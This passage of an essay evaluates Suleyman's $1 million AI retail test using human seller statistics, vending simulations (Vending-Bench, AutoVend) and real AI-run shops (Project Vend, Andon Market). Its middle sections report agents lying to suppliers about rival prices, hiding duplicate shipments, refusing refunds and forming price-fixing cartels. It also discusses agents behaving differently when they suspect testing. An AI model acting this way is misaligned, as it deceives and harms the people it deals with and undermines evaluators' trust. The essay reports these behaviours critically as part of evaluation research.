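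These rates can be checked against records of human sellers. The broadest figures come from *Scaling to $1 Million*, in which Wheat, Chan and Tremper followed about 835,000 new American firms through their Chase bank accounts between 2011 and early 2020. About 4% took in $1 million in their first year, and about 9% did so in at least one of their first five years.

These shares are too high for the present purpose. They refer to revenue, the easiest reading of Suleyman's instruction, and cover all kinds of businesses, not only online shops. Wheat and colleagues left out firms that closed within a year, and they acknowledge that some of the "new" firms may have existed before they opened an account. They also found that most young firms do not grow much beyond their initial revenue. The typical firm that reached $1 million was fairly large from the start, which suggests that starting capital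 matters a lot.

Figures for Amazon are closer to the test but harder to turn into a pass rate. Marketplace Pulse's *100,000 Million-Dollar Amazon Sellers* reports that more than 100,000 of about 2.7 million active sellers worldwide, or nearly 4%, exceed $1 million in annual sales. But many of them have been building their shops for years. Marketplace Pulse's *Veteran Amazon Sellers Increasingly Dominate* finds that over 60% of the top 10,000 sellers on Amazon's American site registered before 2019.

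It also finds that nearly 10% of those top sellers (roughly 1,000) registered within the last two years. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon New Seller Numbers Hit Decade Low in 2025* counts 165,000 sellers who listed their first product on the American site in 2025, down 44% from 2024. That implies about 295,000 new sellers in 2024 and 460,000 over the two years. About 0.2% of them reached the top 10,000. About 51,000 sellers on the site exceed $1 million in sales, so the top 10,000 presumably sell far more than that. If newcomers also make up a tenth of the 51,000, then about 1.1% of new sellers reach $1 million in annual sales within two years. These are rough estimates because the periods don't match exactly. An older comparison gives a similar figure. Kaziukėnas reports in *Amazon Merchants Selling More Than $1 Million a Year* that over a million sellers joined Amazon in a year when the number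 with $1 million in sales rose by only 4,000, or 0.4% of the newcomers. The 4,000 is a net change, since some older sellers rose above $1 million and others fell below it.

The assumed 0.5% is therefore about right for ordinary people if the $1 million is counted as sales and they have two years to reach it. The share who have $1 million in the bank after six months must be much smaller. But many of these sellers hardly tried (over 30% of registered accounts never make a sale), and most presumably started with far less than $100,000. A person who had Suleyman's stake and worked full time would do better than the average, but these figures don't show how much better.

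Amazon's *Small Business Empowerment Report* (2026) says that over 11,000 American sellers increased their sales more than tenfold in 2025. Tenfold is the ratio Suleyman uses, but the figure is little help because it measures sales, not profit, and would include a seller who went from $500 to $6,000.

The assumed 5% pass rate looks high against the human record. Ordinary sellers have general intelligence, so an AI that matched them exactly would pass perhaps 0.5% of the time. Ruling out such a system would take about 600 failures in a row, which it would produce 4.9% of the time. The stakes for those attempts would total $60 million. A 5% pass rate suits a system much better at retail than most people, and the test provides very little evidence about any system below that level.

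### Whether money measures intelligence

Even if an AI passed often enough to rule out luck, its earnings might not be a sign of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes the two because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. This example applies less well to Suleyman's test, because Apple's employees chose the iPhone's factory and set its price, whereas an AI taking the test gets credit for making such decisions itself.

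But income also depends on what buyers happen to want. An AI that could prove new theorems but had no talent for retail would fail the test, and the same AI would earn more in a boom than in a recession. *A Definition of AGI* has a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and lists it among the kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Repeated passes would be good evidence that a system can acquire resources, which fits Suleyman's concept of ACI better than AGI.

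A bank balance also doesn't show how the AI earned the money. *A Definition of AGI* calls workarounds in which a strength makes up for a weakness "capability contortions". For example, a model that cannot form long-term memories may keep months of records on hand and reread them. A shop run this way could make a healthy profit for half a year without anyone noticing that the AI managing it learns nothing. Customers have no reason to mind, but the gap matters to anyone who wants to know whether the system matches a person across most cognitive tasks.

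A narrow trading program might earn the money too. The Language Log post questions the headline version of Suleyman's proposal because people don't usually think that trading systems measure intelligence, "at least not the intelligence of the system rather than its designer". The full proposal avoids this problem by requiring a product, but it doesn't exclude every narrow program. A reader of the post pointed out that very low-quality AI-generated books had just taken over some of Amazon's e-book bestseller lists. If a person discovers that such books sell and writes a program to produce thousands, most of the intelligence is the person's. A tester could guard against this by choosing the product category only after the developer has handed over the system.

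The Amazon figures suggest that most intelligent people would also fail. One reader of Language Log thought that Einstein would have failed, and added that it is trite to say people are useless outside their own field. Trite or not, this means that passing the test can't be a necessary condition for AGI. Suleyman can accept this, because the test can be a useful warning even if many intelligent systems never pass it.

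Competition is a harder problem for him. Suppose an AI finds a niche that can yield a profit of $900,000. If a second AI sells the same product and takes half the customers, each earns $450,000 and both fail, even before they start cutting prices. Demand in such niches is often small. Marketplace Pulse's *U.S. Is Amazon’s Most Beginner-Friendly Marketplace* gives "sourdough starter jar", with 26,766 searches a month in the United States, as an example of a niche that can support a specialist seller. If a jar sells for $40 and costs the seller $23.50 in total, an AI would have to sell about 54,500 jars to gain $900,000 in six months. That is about one sale for every three searches, so three AIs selling jars would need about one sale per search for all of them to pass.

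Marketplace Pulse reports the same effect in the opposite direction on Amazon, where the number of active sellers has fallen by 10% from its peak and traffic per seller has risen by 31% since 2021. A large number of AI sellers would presumably reverse this. An unchanged system could therefore pass one year and fail the next because others had copied its strategy, whereas scores on a mathematics exam don't normally fall because other candidates have learned the subject. Falling returns also weaken Easwaran's argument that a system that can reliably multiply money by ten will soon be very rich, because it may be reliable only while such systems are rare and its stake is small.

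A defender of the test can reply that a capable AI would notice its margins shrinking and move to another product, while a program with a single trick would not. The more general argument for open-ended ventures is that they test planning, persuasion and recovery from error together, whereas most benchmarks test them separately, if at all. If a factory delivers 2,000 jars with lids that don't fit, the AI has to notice the fault, persuade the factory to replace them, delay its advertising, write to the customers who have already paid and decide whether it still has enough cash for the next order. An AI that is good at each of these tasks in isolation may still handle the combination badly.

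I think this is a good reason to watch an AI run a business, but it does not support using a tenfold return as the pass mark. An AI that handled the faulty lids very well might finish with $140,000, while one that never met a problem because its first novelty sold out might finish with $1 million. The evidence of planning and recovery is in the record of what the AI did, and the pass mark is not based on that record.

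### A better trial

Running the test many times would help most, and the tester has to decide beforehand how many passes are enough. With the illustrative rates of 5% and 0.5%, a rule that requires at least two passes in sixty runs would accept 81% of capable systems and fewer than 4% of incapable ones. The runs must also be reasonably independent. Sixty copies of one model might all choose the same kitchen gadget in the same Christmas season, and if it became a hit, their passes would all reflect one lucky guess. Assigning the runs different product categories and starting months would reduce this problem.

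A lower pass mark would make the trial much cheaper. Suppose the tester chose a mark that capable systems reach half the time and incapable ones 5% of the time. A pass would still have a likelihood ratio of 10, but a capable system would fail five times in a row only 3% of the time, so five runs would be about as informative as sixty under the original mark. The total stakes would fall from $6 million to $500,000. But a lower mark is also easier to reach by luck. A gambler making fair bets can double the money half the time, so the tester would have to check the 5% pass rate for incapable systems, for example by giving the same stake to a simple program that picks products at random from a supplier's catalogue. Publishing every final balance, not just the number of passes, would also remove the advantage of betting everything on a long shot.

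Results from matched human founders would show whether the task is hard for people under the same conditions. The founders should have the same stake, deadline, product categories and starting months as the AI, because demand and competition change from year to year. If 1% of them passed, the tester would need 100 founders and $10 million to expect one success, so comparing final balances makes more sense than comparing pass rates. The tester must also decide whether to recruit experienced sellers or ordinary adults, and which software they may use. Amazon says that its AI-powered Seller Assistant has more than 230,000 monthly users and that sellers accept its recommended actions over 90% of the time. A founder who followed its recommendations that often would be a poor example of what people can achieve without AI.

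The accounts should include all costs, such as computing, paid human help, refunds, tax and money owed to suppliers. Platform charges alone can determine the result. Marketplace Pulse reports that Amazon now takes more than 50% of many sellers' revenue, including charges for fulfilment and advertising. On a $40 product, that is more than $20. To stay within the earlier limit of $23.50 in costs per unit for a six-month pass, the AI would then have less than $3.50 to make the product and get it to the warehouse.

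I suggested earlier that the venture should trade under an unknown name, and this rule should apply to the human founders too. It should also cover mailing lists and the developer's social media accounts. An AI may still build its own audience during the trial, since attracting customers is part of the job.

Finally, an independent accountant should audit the books. Otherwise a developer could give friends $1 million to buy the product. If the platform kept half, the other half would return to the venture, so the developer could report $1 million in sales at a real cost of about $500,000 plus the goods. An auditor can contact a sample of buyers and value unsold stock at what someone would pay for it. The auditor should also read the AI's messages and logs to find out whether a person made the important decisions and what the AI did when the lids didn't fit.

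## Simulated businesses run by AI models

Sixty real ventures with $100,000 each would tie up $6 million, and the market would change while they ran. In a simulation, software plays the customers and suppliers and the stake is imaginary, so every run can start under the same conditions and the tester pays only for computing. At the prices in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), sixty simulated years of running a vending machine would cost about $49,000 with GPT-6 Astra and about $6,000 with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol. The tester also has a record of what each agent wrote and bought, and can use it to find out how the agent made its money.

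Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test whether an AI can keep a business going for months. The owner of a vending machine only has to buy drinks and snacks, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The company chose such a simple business so that a failure would point to a lack of persistence and consistency, not to the difficulty of any single task.

### How the simulation works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots. The agent can send emails, search the web, and check its stock and bank balance. To fill the machine, change a price or collect the cash, it has to send written instructions to a second AI agent, which plays a human worker. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history,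 roughly 20,000 words, so it has tools for keeping notes.

To buy stock, the agent looks up wholesalers and emails them. If the address belongs to a real company, the language model GPT-4o writes a reply overnight, using information from the web about what that company sells. An order must specify products, quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later, and the agent must then get them into the machine.

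GPT-4o also sets three numbers for each product: a reference price, the base sales per day, and the price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Every day the simulator calculates

sales = base sales × price factor × day of the week × month × weather × variety,

then adds random noise and caps the result at the number of items in the machine. The variety factor rewards a good range of products and can halve sales if there are too many. Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2, base sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5, so that each 1% increase in price cuts sales by about 1.5%. At $2.40, which is 20% above the reference price, the agent would sell about seven cans. If each can costs $1, the daily profit falls from $10 to $9.80, so the higher price gains nothing. The agent has to work this out from its own sales.

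The machine costs the agent $2 a day. An agent that can't pay this fee for ten days in a row is bankrupt, and its run ends. In the first version, runs that didn't end in bankruptcy stopped after 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's net worth, which was its cash (including any still in the machine) plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

### The first results

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models in February 2025, running each five times with a starting balance of $500. The models are now far out of date, but their failures show why a single run is poor evidence. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476 because it sold nothing and paid the daily fee twelve times. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and four of the nine models averaged less than $500.

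One person with no prior knowledge of the task also played, finishing with $844 after five hours. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini averaged more. Backlund and Petersson expected people's results to vary much less than the models', but one player can't show how much people vary, and their evidence was mainly that player's view that bankruptcy was very unlikely.

Most breakdowns began with a small misunderstanding about deliveries. The agent would order its worker to fill the machine on the morning of the arrival date a supplier had emailed, but the goods often came later in the day, so the worker reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Anthropic's smaller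 Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily demands, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions in ordinary sentences instead of using its tools, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.

Running out of memory does not explain these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate experiment, agents with larger memories did worse.

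### Vending-Bench 2

After running real vending machines, Andon Labs revised the simulation to add dishonest suppliers, delivery problems and refund demands. Some suppliers switch the goods after agreeing on a deal, and even honest ones bargain hard. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. Each run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The score is the bank balance at the end, so unsold stock doesn't count.

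The best models now earn many times what Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, despite the harder conditions. These are Andon Labs' averages from September 2026.

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the $500 stake | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 | 15% |

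The last column compares each balance with Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn. Each score is an average of only five or six runs. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists five, while its report on the newer models lists six for every model, although the averages for Astra and Opus 5 are the same in both. The leaderboard gives Astra a margin of error of $1,074, about the size of its lead over GPT-6 Sol, so a repeat of the experiment might reverse their order. The table also leaves out the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

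### What a balance of $15,515 means

Astra multiplied its money by 31, about three times the ratio in Suleyman's test, though it had a whole year. A gambler who started with the same $500 and made fair bets would still have $500 on average, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But, as with Opus 4.6's sixteenfold gain, the multiple is high partly because the stake is low. If Astra had started with $5,000 and made the same profit, it would have multiplied its money by only four. In the first version, Backlund and Petersson raised GPT-4o mini's stake from $500 to $2,500, and it sold only slightly more items, though the results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

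Astra's balance easily exceeds a pass mark based on the stake, but falls far short of one based on the estimated $63,000 that the business could earn. That estimate does not come from a trial with people. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, and the line rises by $822 a month. At that rate, models would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000, but there is no strong reason to expect the scores to follow a straight line.

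The scores also leave out the cost of the model. Andon Labs puts the API fees, which developers charge for access to a model, at $810 for a simulated year with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra's fees exceed the agent's whole stake and come to $2.22 a day, so an agent that paid for its own computing would spend more on that than on the machine. Andon Labs stresses that GPT-6 Sol gets 93% of Astra's score for an eighth of the price. After subtracting these fees, Astra still has more money than GPT-6 Sol, with $14,705 against $14,324. The actual bills may be lower, since Andon Labs' cost comparison ignores the discounts that developers give for text a model has already processed.

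In the simulation, Astra's profit was about 19 times its API fees, and GPT-6 Sol's was about 134 times. Computing costs were much higher relative to income in a real shop that Andon Labs runs with an AI manager. According to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a talk by the company, the shop had revenue of $17,194 and token costs of $15,744. Token costs were therefore 92% of revenue, before rent, wages or stock. If computing costs count as an expense, a model that does very well in the simulation could still run a real business at a loss.

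### How the agents made their money

Andon Labs read the agents' emails, notes and reasoning, and found that several agents had deceived their suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, it counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it also misses lies about prices the model can no longer see when its reasoning doesn't show that it meant to lie.

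The lies were mostly about competing offers. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts for months before the owner retired. The real relationship had lasted about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had just refused. The competing supplier matched the false price, which saved 35 cents a can.

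Other misconduct involved deliveries and customers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments. It also refused most refund requests, and Opus 5.5 refused refunds too. Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and GPT-5.5's claims about prices had matched the facts. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had seen lie to suppliers.

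Agents have fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that the agents in a July 2026 game knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. All of them were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. It gave up one cent of profit per bottle, earning 64 cents instead of 65, to attract customers from two rivals that were keeping to the agreement.

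GPT-5.6 Sol won that game with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) lists Opus 5 first with $11,182, but this is its average when it runs a machine alone. In later games, all the models also earned less when competing than when alone. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in the arena, 27% less than on its own, while Grok 4.7 earned 25% less and Opus 5.5 12% less.

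The tendency to collude has risen and fallen from one Claude model to the next. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6, which formed the cartel mentioned earlier, also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model joined fewer cartels than earlier ones, with no evidence of their deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to the old behaviour. Fable 5 planned to sell stock to a competitor until the competitor depended on it, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other, unpublished business simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

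### Whether dishonesty pays

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, as did Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5. These results don't establish that honesty reduces earnings, because the models differ in many other ways. Giving up cartels also can't have caused Opus 5.5's lower average, which comes from runs in which it had no rivals. Astra has the highest score without having told a lie, so deception isn't necessary for success in this simulation. A better experiment would run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest and compare the balances.

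A test scored only on money gives honest and dishonest earnings the same credit, which is a problem even if dishonesty rarely increases profits. A rule against lying to suppliers would disqualify GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5, but not Astra. Suleyman's later condition that the money be made legally might not rule out such lies. Price-fixing among competitors is illegal in many countries, but human buyers often bluff about rival offers, and few of them end up in court.

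The agents' instructions probably contribute too. They tell the agent to maximise profit and state that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", so refusing a refund improves its score. Suleyman's instruction to make $1 million has the same defect. An agent might behave differently if its instructions gave equal weight to honest dealing.

It is also unclear whether the agents believe that the people they deal with are real. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, quoted by Futurism, thinks that models used to be confused even about being AIs but now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation". Such a model could easily suspect a simulation, especially if it has a tool for skipping to the next day. It might then lie freely because it thinks no real supplier would be harmed, or behave unusually well because it expects testers to read its emails. Rates of misconduct in a simulation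 could therefore be higher or lower than in a real shop. The scores could be affected too, because an agent that thinks the money is imaginary may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Comparing the models with a simple program

A high balance is hard to interpret without knowing what a program with no general intelligence would earn in the same simulation. Backlund and Petersson compared their models only with one another and with one person. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a program without general intelligence. In its simulation, one agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, campuses, housing, shopping areas and offices for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan (roughly $6,000). The agent chooses from 1,372 products, which go first to a shared warehouse. Each worker's visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, however many items the worker adds or removes.

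The simulated customers have a firmer basis than those in the first Vending-Bench. Shi and colleagues used six months of sales records from 99 real machines and checked the simulator against later sales they had held back. It reproduced total sales to within 0.7%. For a single machine in a single week, its error was 47%, compared with 56% from assuming that the previous month's sales would continue. They did not check how customers respond to price, so pricing is the least well-supported part of the simulation.

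The comparison program follows standard stock-control rules. It estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks the machines weekly, tests small price changes, and has access only to the information available to the agents.

| Manager | Final net assets (yuan) | Multiple of the stake | Yuan gained per dollar of API fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 7.7 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | 5.3 | none charged |
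| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 3.7 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 3.3 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 2.6 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 2.3 | 1,920 |

All 15 runs of the AI models made money, but only the three with GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. In CEO-Bench, the simulated software company described earlier, a set of fixed rules also beat nearly all the models. The rules in AutoVend contain a lot of human knowledge about running a shop, so a model that loses to them isn't necessarily incompetent. But they show that a program with no general intelligence can multiply its money by five in half a year, so a large multiple in a simulated shop shouldn't count as a sign of AGI until a simple program has tried the same task. Astra's multiple of 31 may well be higher than such a program could reach, but Andon Labs' published averages aren't enough to establish that.

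GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the program is large, though Shi and colleagues ran each model only three times, always in the same simulated world. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but gained about 2.9 times as much.

The mistakes in AutoVend are less dramatic than the emails to the FBI and more like a careless manager's. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, including 80 more units of an item when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to send a worker to add four items to a campus machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost no stock but left machines completely empty a quarter of the time. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to distribute more units than it had, corrected the error, and repeated it five days later.

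Such repetition matters for a test of general intelligence, since learning from experience is part of what people mean by the term. Shi and colleagues found that the agents' daily gains were lower late in the simulation than early on in 13 of the 15 runs. They caution that this decline doesn't prove the agents failed to learn, because the season and the agents' stock had also changed. But the profits provide no evidence of learning either.

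Researchers built several other simulated businesses in 2026. Shi and colleagues list RetailBench, in which an agent runs a supermarket; MerchantBench and StoreBench, which each have one online shop; E-Commerce Bench, which has up to four; and Business Arena, which has a shop that sells across borders. The online shops resemble Suleyman's retail platform more closely than a vending machine does.

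### What the simulations leave out

The agents in Vending-Bench and AutoVend don't have to invent anything. Vending-Bench 2 instructs them to stock "popular products that you can buy from wholesalers", and AutoVend supplies a catalogue. A designer could let the agent create a new snack, but would then have to decide, without the sales records that exist for cola, how many simulated people would buy it. The only way to find out the real demand is to offer the snack to real people, as Suleyman's test requires.

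The simulated customers also walk past the machine every day, so the agent never has to make them aware of it. Finding customers has been the hardest part for agents in real trials. In the Million-Bench, Andon Labs reports that a venture called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and that another called Tacky & Bright made no sales and lost $95. In the company's own simulation, a reasonably competent agent would have made sales from the first day it had stock in the machine.

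A simulation enforces only the laws its designer thought to include. AutoVend fines the agent 1,000 yuan for every expired item it sells, which makes that offence unprofitable. A designer could also add a fine for price-fixing, but would have had difficulty foreseeing a made-up distributor who had just retired. Real regulators and courts can deal with offences that nobody listed in advance. A simulated business also stops existing when the simulation ends, so nobody can sue it afterwards.

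Reputation is missing for a similar reason. Andon Labs says that sales depend on factors such as the day, the season, the weather and the price, but does not mention how the agent treated earlier customers. If that treatment doesn't affect sales, an agent can refuse a refund and keep the money without losing later sales. A real customer might complain to the building's manager or warn colleagues, and a real supplier might call the distributor whose prices the agent had quoted. Anthropic described a test in the physical world as the logical next step after Vending-Bench, and in Project Vend it put Claude in charge of a small shop in its office.

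## Real shops run by AI agents

The first shop in Project Vend was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. Anthropic and Andon Labs set it up in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it was running by March 2025. The agent in charge, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from employees on Slack, the office messaging system. Under its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his blog post *Project Vend*, it owned a vending machine, had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

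The customers and their money were real, but Andon Labs staged part of the supply. Its staff filled the refrigerator when Claudius asked for help and played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers but much worse at making money. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After another employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius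 announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

The shop lost money. Anthropic blamed poor tools and instructions for many of the mistakes, and suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the company's attempts to fix these problems. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it software for keeping track of customers, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also ask customers to pay before it placed an order. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. It still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

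One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Its prices rose and its promised deliveries got slower, but the quotes became realistic. Adding a second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

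It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools, instructions and customers changed too. Employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Andon Labs also bought a laser-etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from engraved tungsten cubes. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also had to approve purchases, since Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay by itself.

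Colleagues stopped the agents from making two illegal deals. An engineer proposed buying onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound before another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Suleyman's later condition that the AI earn its money legally is hard to apply to a business like this, because the agents stayed within the law only with help.

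Anthropic's employees grew bored with tricking Claudius, so the company handed control of another machine to reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes the Journal's account, in which the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

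This result probably exaggerates the danger, because most shops don't have a newsroom of customers working together to get everything for free. But an online shop is open to everyone, and a buyer who finds a trick that works can post it for others to copy. The customers in Vending-Bench can't try such tricks, because they buy according to a formula.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs next gave an agent called Luna a whole shop on Union Street in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna a payment card, internet access and $100,000, the same stake as in Suleyman's test, and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop, Andon Market, opened on April 10, 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

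Luna did much of the preparation itself. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that it advertised jobs and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It hired two shop assistants at $22 to $24 an hour and wrote a handbook for them.

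Luna chose odd stock. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, mentions two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and many candles. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale. The goods had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna the prices. A mug cost $28 and a handful of pistachios cost $14. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) adds that Luna charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25.

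Luna was a slightly tougher negotiator than Claudius. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes a customer who offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount and got a free sweatshirt. But when an NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle, Luna refused.

By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to Accounting Today. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes the same amount as money spent, which differs from a loss because some of a new shop's early spending goes on stock it can still sell. Luna forecast a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders of Andon Labs thought this unlikely but hoped better models would make the shop profitable before the lease ran out.

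They were right about the three months. The balance had dropped to $61,186 by August, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which cites TIME magazine. In mid-September, etailment put it at just over $60,000. The shop had taken in about $20,000 in five months and used about $20,000 worth of AI. Its sales averaged roughly $130 a day, less than a third of the $408.75 that the Project Vend machines took in on one good day.

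### Which costs the $100,000 covers

The balance fell by almost $40,000, but the size of the loss depends on which bills Luna has to pay. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500.

If the published figures are right and the balance fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, about $60,000 left the account. Andon Market's website lists 56 opening hours a week, so one assistant at $22 an hour costs about $27,000 over five months. The table shows how much of the $60,000 would remain for stock, decoration and everything else, depending on which of the large bills the account paid.

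| Bills paid from the account | Five-month cost | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, wages and computing | $84,500 | −$24,500 |
| Rent and wages | $64,500 | −$4,500 |
| Rent and computing | $57,500 | $2,500 |
| Wages and computing | $47,000 | $13,000 |
| Rent only | $37,500 | $22,500 |
| Wages only | $27,000 | $33,000 |
| Computing only | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The account can't have paid both rent and wages, even if Luna got all its stock free. Rent and computing together would leave only $2,500 for the painters and five months of candles. Andon Labs therefore almost certainly pays at least one of the large bills itself, and probably two. Computing is likely one of them, since etailment describes it as a bill Andon Labs owes Anthropic. Rent may be the other, since Accounting Today reports that Andon Labs committed to the lease and then gave Luna the $100,000 to run the shop.

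These estimates could be wrong. The opening hours may have changed, and scheduling mistakes once closed the shop for several days. Luna also applied for credit, according to bzh.life. If it received a loan, more than $60,000 could have left the account.

The business as a whole has lost much more than $40,000, whoever pays the bills. Rent, one assistant and computing together cost about $84,500 and sales brought in $20,000, so the loss is at least $64,500 before the cost of the goods.

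Luna also set its target too low, calculating that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent costs about $250 a day, one assistant $176 and computing about $130, which comes to about $556 before the cost of stock. If Luna buys goods for half their selling price, the shop would need sales of more than $1,100 a day to break even, over eight times its current sales.

### What people did for Luna

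People still make some decisions at Andon Market, so it is an exaggeration for Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, to describe its businesses as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the shop assistants, who get guaranteed pay whatever Luna decides. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages. Software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule, and staff can then intervene on Slack. According to etailment, they have had to do so several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

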